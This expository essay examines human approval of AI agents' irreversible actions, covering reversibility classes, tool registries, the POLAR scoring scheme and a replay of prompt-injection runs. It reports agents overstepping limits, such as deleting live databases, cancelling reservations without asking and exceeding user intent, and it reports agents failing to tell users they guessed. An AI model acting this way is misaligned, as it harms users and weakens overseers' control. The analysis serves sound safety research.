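Sunstein argues that holding an irreversible action until someone is sure also causes irreversible losses. If a company delays an oil project in Alaska by five years, the oil is not available when people would otherwise have used it, and that loss cannot be undone. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a job offer that the firm holds for review so long that the candidate accepts another.

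The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a different objection after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to a scientific magazine, he argued that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them. Anyone who refuses to act without a guarantee against error can never do anything new or find out which dangers are real. Early versions of a technology are unreliable, and later ones improve only because people used the early ones.

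The PocketOS case offers some support for this. The deletion harmed PocketOS, but it also exposed a gap between Railway's website and its programming interface, and all of Railway's customers now have 48 hours to undo a deletion through either.

In the stock example, suppose no check can reveal whether the stock will sell, so the firm can learn only by buying some. It buys a tenth of the batch, which gains or loses $10, and buys the rest only if the first part sells. This trial is worth $56 on average, or $46 if waiting a day for the result costs the usual $10. That is a little less than the firm gets by waiting for a perfect check, but more than twice what it gets by buying the whole batch at once.

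A trial limits losses only if the harm comes in small pieces and someone notices it. An agent can send a new offer to a tenth of the customers and stop if they complain. But if it posts the customer database online, the first error does all the damage.

In the letter, Wildavsky warns that relying on recovery alone would overwhelm people's ability to respond, and recommends guarding in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous harms. In the later book *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but considers learning from errors the better strategy in most cases. On this view, a firm should hold for human approval only the irreversible actions that could do serious damage, rather than all of the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, and let its agents make mistakes with the rest.

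### A test: stopping a computer attack

Approval in advance works poorly against a fast computer attack, because the damage spreads during the delay. Suppose a malicious program that scrambles files infects one of a firm's 1,000 computers, and the number infected doubles every minute. After nine minutes it has infected 512 computers, and a minute later all of them. A security officer who needs ten minutes to read the alert and approve a response will be too late. An AI agent that disconnects the infected computers within a minute might lose two.

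Suppose that each infected computer costs the firm $1,000 and that disconnecting part of the network costs $5,000 in lost work. If one alarm in 100 is real, disconnecting after all 100 costs $500,000 and avoids a loss of nearly $1 million. Letting the agent act without approval is worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 200 is real.

The calculation leaves out attackers who learn how the agent behaves. They could fake an attack to make a shop disconnect itself on its busiest day. Agents also make their own mistakes worse. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. The firm could limit how many computers the agent may disconnect before it has to wait for a person, though a real attack might spread past that limit.

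This example supports the objection to delay only for actions like disconnecting a computer, which is easy to reverse and preserves the firm's other choices. When regulators don't know how large an irreversible harm might be, Sunstein (2006) recommends in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that they pay for an "option" to prevent it later, much as the firm pays $5,000 here.

Wiping the infected computers immediately might destroy the only copies of files that the malicious program had not yet scrambled, along with the logs that would show how the attacker got in. Urgency doesn't justify this, because a disconnected computer can't infect the others, and a person can decide an hour later whether to wipe it. Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach similarly: "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

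The hardest cases offer no harmless way to gain time. During a cyberattack on a hospital, disconnecting the network might cut nurses off from patients' monitors, but leaving it connected might let the attack do the same. Fisher describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where spending on cleaner equipment and emitting more greenhouse gas are both hard to reverse. In the research Fisher reviews, which should matter more depends on how long each lasts and how much damage people expect.

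Nobody can work that out in the minute the attack allows, so the hospital has to decide beforehand which systems the agent may disconnect, perhaps the billing computers but not those in intensive care. Staff can spend weeks on that decision and rehearse it in a drill, and the agent can then apply it in seconds.

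## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

A hospital can decide in advance which of its systems an agent may disconnect. A common proposal is to sort all of an agent's actions in advance, so that the agent takes reversible actions without asking and a person approves only the rest.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could save a lot of labor if Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible is right. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour would need approval for only eight of them, and one reviewer could spend several minutes on each. Those eight also deserve the most attention because, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later, so a mistake in it can affect the whole task.

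But the software has to pick out those eight actions before the agent takes them. Suppose it recognizes 90% of irreversible actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Each hour it sends the reviewer about seven irreversible actions and 50 reversible ones, so only about one request in eight is for an irreversible action. It also misses about 19 irreversible actions a day. The proposal therefore depends on how accurately anyone can sort actions in advance.

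### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tools into five classes, and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What puts an action in it | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | It changes nothing outside the agent | Act | `git_diff_staged` shows the changes waiting to go into the next commit |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the full earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | `git_commit` saves those changes to the project's history |
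| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget that a person has approved | `create_table` adds a table to a database |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | `git_reset` clears the list of changes waiting for the next commit |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Never act without explicit approval | `write_query` changes or deletes rows in a database |

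Their software makes fewer distinctions than the table. By default, it asks a person about R2, R3 and R4 actions and keeps the user's existing settings for R0 and R1. The boundary between R1 and R2 matters most because it determines whether the software asks.

The classes sort actions by whether they can be undone, not by how much harm they do. Clearing a list of staged changes is a minor action, but it can't always be undone, because the list may hold an older version of a file than the one on disk. Adding the file again would then stage the newer version instead of restoring the old selection. Changing one row of a database may be just as minor, but `write_query` commits the change before it returns, so there is no open transaction left to cancel.

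Researchers also disagree about how to classify common actions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes and counts a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if someone can later delete the message. An agent could send emails within a budget under the first scheme but would need approval for each one under the second. No single class suits every email, because a correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked diagnosis.

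### Disagreements about the labels

With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi drafted a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside software to offer tools to agents. The registry puts 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible.

This share is far higher than Anthropic's 0.8%, partly because the registry rates each tool by its broadest possible effect. It also counts tools, whereas Anthropic counted actions, and an agent may read files thousands of times for each message it sends. Zhai and colleagues similarly use the share of an agent's tools that are reversible to estimate how many costly actions it will take, which works only if the agent uses all its tools equally often.

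The registry also suggests that the proposal may add little to a simpler rule that lets an agent read freely but requires approval for every change. The simpler rule already lets the 333 tools in R0 run without approval, and allowing restorable actions as well would add only 31 more.

Many tools already carry labels from their makers. MCP lets a maker mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or able to affect the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the translated class differed from the registry's for 118 of them. It was more cautious for 85 tools and less cautious for 33. The labels cannot express compensation, so no tool could be translated to R2.

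Using the makers' labels instead of the registry would change whether the software asks a person for approval for 61 tools. It would add requests for 41 tools and remove them for 20, including ten that the registry lists as irreversible and the makers label as read-only. The MCP standard warns developers not to trust these labels unless they trust the source.

The registry may be wrong in many of these cases too. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries, rated 148, and agreed with the draft rating on only 75. In 67 cases the new rating was more cautious. Sufi made 139 of the ratings by approving AI suggestions in batches, so the review was not independent and the 51% agreement does not measure the registry's accuracy.

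Sufi kept 28 of the 34 read-only tools in R0 but only one of the 31 restorable tools in R1, moving 15 of the others to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Read-only tools were fairly easy to recognize, but the ratings disagreed on almost all the restorable ones, which the proposal would newly free from advance approval.

Some of the disagreement came from questions the definitions leave open. If saving a document also notifies a colleague, has someone outside seen the change? If only an administrator can restore a setting, does the change count as one the agent's owner can undo? The AI also made clear mistakes, such as suggesting R0 for a browser search tool because it had overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

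### Why a tool has no fixed class

No registry could give every tool a fixed class, because the class depends on what the agent asks the tool to do. For example, a file-editing tool may change nothing when run with its preview option but rewrite the file without it. The registry therefore has rules that lower a tool's class for particular requests.

Such rules have to recognize requests that are known to be safe, because looking for dangerous words isn't enough. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi's software gave the expected class in all 738 tests of its rules. They derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the tests show that the software follows the rules but not that the rules are right.

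An action's class also depends on the setting. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Deleting the trash does no harm, but deleting an old-looking settings file destroys the only copy of the passwords for the live system. The agent uses the same command for both, and the command doesn't show whether another copy exists.

Software can look up some of these facts when the agent is about to act. Anthropic says its classifier for Claude Code now checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one. The classifier also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

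A firm can also change an action's class by changing the setting in which it runs. For example, `write_query` may become restorable if the firm's software saves the old database rows before the query runs. Waghmare and Sufi allow this reclassification only if the software first confirms the saved copy, and they never allow it for disclosures.

### How many requests remain

Waghmare and Sufi tested their scheme on records of 2,158 earlier agent runs, all based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads, and tau²-bench, in which the agent serves customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They worked out where each of several rules would have paused the agents to ask a person, without running the agents again.

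A proposed rule, called the session guard, makes an action's class depend on what the agent has already done. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any action that could send information out as R4, unless the firm has approved the destination. Fetching a web page counts, because the requested address can carry stolen data.

They compared the guard with a read/write rule, which requires approval for every change, and a severity rule, which requires approval only for the actions that look most serious.

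| Rule | Attack actions paused, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rule | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could trace it to a particular action in 29 of them. The guard would have paused that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the read/write rule. This advantage disappeared when Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching a web page as ordinary reading instead of a possible leak.

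In the harmless runs, the guard would have made nine more requests than the read/write rule, an increase of about 0.5%. Either rule would have made a request for roughly 22% of the 8,761 tool calls in those runs.

For an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour, that would be 217 requests, enough to occupy nearly four reviewers if each request takes a minute. Approving every action would take 17 reviewers. But almost all of the saving comes from letting the agent read without permission, and a firm can do that without sorting the agent's other actions by reversibility.

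Saving copies in advance did not help much either. Agents added text to files 59 times, and private copies could have made 15 of those changes reversible. Only one of the 15 was in a harmless run, so saved copies would have spared reviewers one request out of 1,904.

Sorting actions this way may cut approval requests more in other kinds of work. Most of the harmless runs involved customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds, and the replay gave the agents no budget for compensable actions. A firm that let its agent refund up to $50 without asking would get fewer requests. Coding agents mostly edit files under version control, and Claude Code can already make such edits without approval.

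In these records, the severity rule would have sent reviewers 43% fewer requests than the guard, but it would have done so by missing more attacks, 20 of the 29 in total.

### POLAR

The five classes rest on a label for each tool. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead have software look for a sequence of actions that would reverse what the agent is about to do. A person first writes a table of how each tool's effects could be reversed. The software then works backwards from the last proposed action and gives each step a score:

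- If another tool exactly reverses the step, the score is the author's confidence in that entry, up to 1.
- If the step is reversible only under some condition, it gets the same score when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If another tool compensates for the step at some loss, the score is the confidence reduced by the loss. With a confidence of 0.95 and a 10% loss, it is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.
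- If the step uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system, the score is 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80.

Suppose an airline's agent is handling a complaint and proposes three steps together. Marking the booking "under review" scores 1.0 because the agent can remove the mark. Adding a suitcase scores 0.9 because removing it later costs a small fee. Emailing the customer a voucher scores 0 because nobody can unsend the email. The sequence scores 0, so POLAR blocks it and names the email as the reason. Without the email, the sequence would score 0.9 and go ahead.

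Averaging the scores in a long sequence can hide a step that can't be undone. Nine steps at 1.0 and one at 0 average 0.9, which would pass. Scoring the sequence by its weakest step avoids this but misses losses that add up. Twenty steps at 0.9 score the same as one, even if each incurs a fee. POLAR adds up losses only when choosing among several recovery paths that already meet the threshold, and it picks the one with the lowest total.

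Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on tau²-bench with six small and medium-sized models, making 150 attempts for each combination of model and business. The average reward, which measures how well the agent completed its task on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, but the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. On shop tasks, the stronger models' rewards fell by more than half, from 0.455 to 0.213 and from 0.383 to 0.173.

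In the shop, POLAR blocked returns and exchanges most often. It classed these as effects outside the system, but they are often what the customer wants. The tested version refused such actions outright. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the customer to confirm, which might have avoided many of these losses, but their records were too incomplete to compare its results.

It is also unclear whether POLAR's gains came from its search for ways to undo an action. The airline table listed no exact reversals, so a version of POLAR that accepted only exact reversals refused nearly every change. That version raised one weak model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent that often makes the wrong change may do better by making none. Kang and colleagues caution that reward does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

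The choice of threshold also matters. Among the airline decisions for which POLAR had found some way to undo the action, 37% met the threshold of 0.80, but only 18% would have met a threshold of 0.85. A slightly higher estimate of a rebooking fee could therefore determine whether an agent may change a flight.

### Earlier work on reversibility

Kang and colleagues draw on automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal. Planning researchers call an action reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the state before it.

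Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have tried to teach agents which actions are reversible. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained an agent both to do its task and to return to its starting point, and stopped it before it entered a state from which it probably could not return. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) penalized an agent for cutting itself off from states it could otherwise have reached. The agent then loses reward for breaking a vase, even if nobody wrote a rule about vases.

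In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to judge which of two observations came first. If a broken vase always comes after a whole one, the change is probably irreversible.

These methods need plenty of experience, which an agent can collect in a simulation but not safely on a firm's real systems, where it could permanently delete the only customer database. This may be why the newer schemes rely on tables that people write.

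### Whether agents recognize irreversible actions

A firm would have less need to sort actions if the agent stopped before making irreversible mistakes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether agents do this with requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched that name. The cancellation tool's description stated that the action was permanent.

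When the search listed one reservation but gave the total as two, 36 earlier models went ahead with a cancellation 54% of the time. When it listed both, those models did so 20% of the time. Three newer models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) looked up the second reservation every time and never canceled either one without asking.

The newer models did much worse when the search gave no sign of a second reservation, canceling the one they saw in 93% to 100% of runs, as often as when only one existed. Adding a note that other reservations might match reduced this to between 3% and 14%. The models' caution therefore depends on what their tools show them, and a firm can make them more cautious by changing the tools.

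Zhao and colleagues also told 13 of the earlier models that they could undo the action. Models that had held back before now acted more often, which the policy for R1 allows. But that policy also requires the agent to notify the user, who has no reason to undo anything without knowing that the agent guessed. Of the 12 models that acted after the search showed a second reservation, 11 mentioned it in at most half of those runs.

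These tests make irreversible actions easier to recognize than they are in practice, because the tool's description says that the action is permanent. A real command that deletes a file gives no warning that the file is the only copy. *Overeager Coding Agents* raises a similar objection to tests that list in the prompt what an agent may do, since the agent then only has to match its actions against the list.

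*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by recreating ten incidents in which agents had destroyed something, including Replit's deletion of a live database. The experiment ran two coding products, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, without human approval. Neither caused harm in any of its 27 sessions across nine of the ten incidents, and both asked for permission in the Replit case. With so few sessions, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 10%.

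In the tenth incident, both products deleted data every time. The files involved were placeholders for the real ones, and neither model noticed the difference. A placeholder can pass the user's own test for a good copy, for example by having the right checksum, a short code used to confirm that two files match. An agent may be careful about deletion in general and still be wrong about whether a copy exists.

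Newer models are not always better than older ones at avoiding destructive actions. In a summary of *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), bayesiansapien (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on this measure, GPT-5.4 scored 0.86 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90. GPT-5.5 also undid its own changes, and only those, perfectly in 52% of cases, up from 18% for GPT-5.4. A firm that relies on correction should therefore not assume that the agent can reverse its own changes.

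OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. A firm that replaces its agent's model therefore has to test for these behaviors again.

### Approving by habit

Sorting helps only if the person who gets the remaining requests reads them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. If one request in 200 deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests.

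The experiment with paid testers is better evidence. In it, Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. If reviewers were as inattentive to the session guard's requests as the testers were, they would refuse about four of the 29 attack actions that it paused.

By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have switched off permission requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

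Anthropic found that people who have used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving actions in advance to a form of correction.

The number of requests may matter as much as their content, because the testers did worst after 50 or more requests. At the session guard's rate of 217 requests an hour, a reviewer would get 50 in 14 minutes. At the eight irreversible actions an hour that Anthropic's estimate implies, that would take more than six hours.

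People also pay more attention to some kinds of request than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. A firm could therefore have the agent list its irreversible steps in the plan, where the reviewer can see what each is for. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, and users may have rejected many because they wanted the work done differently.
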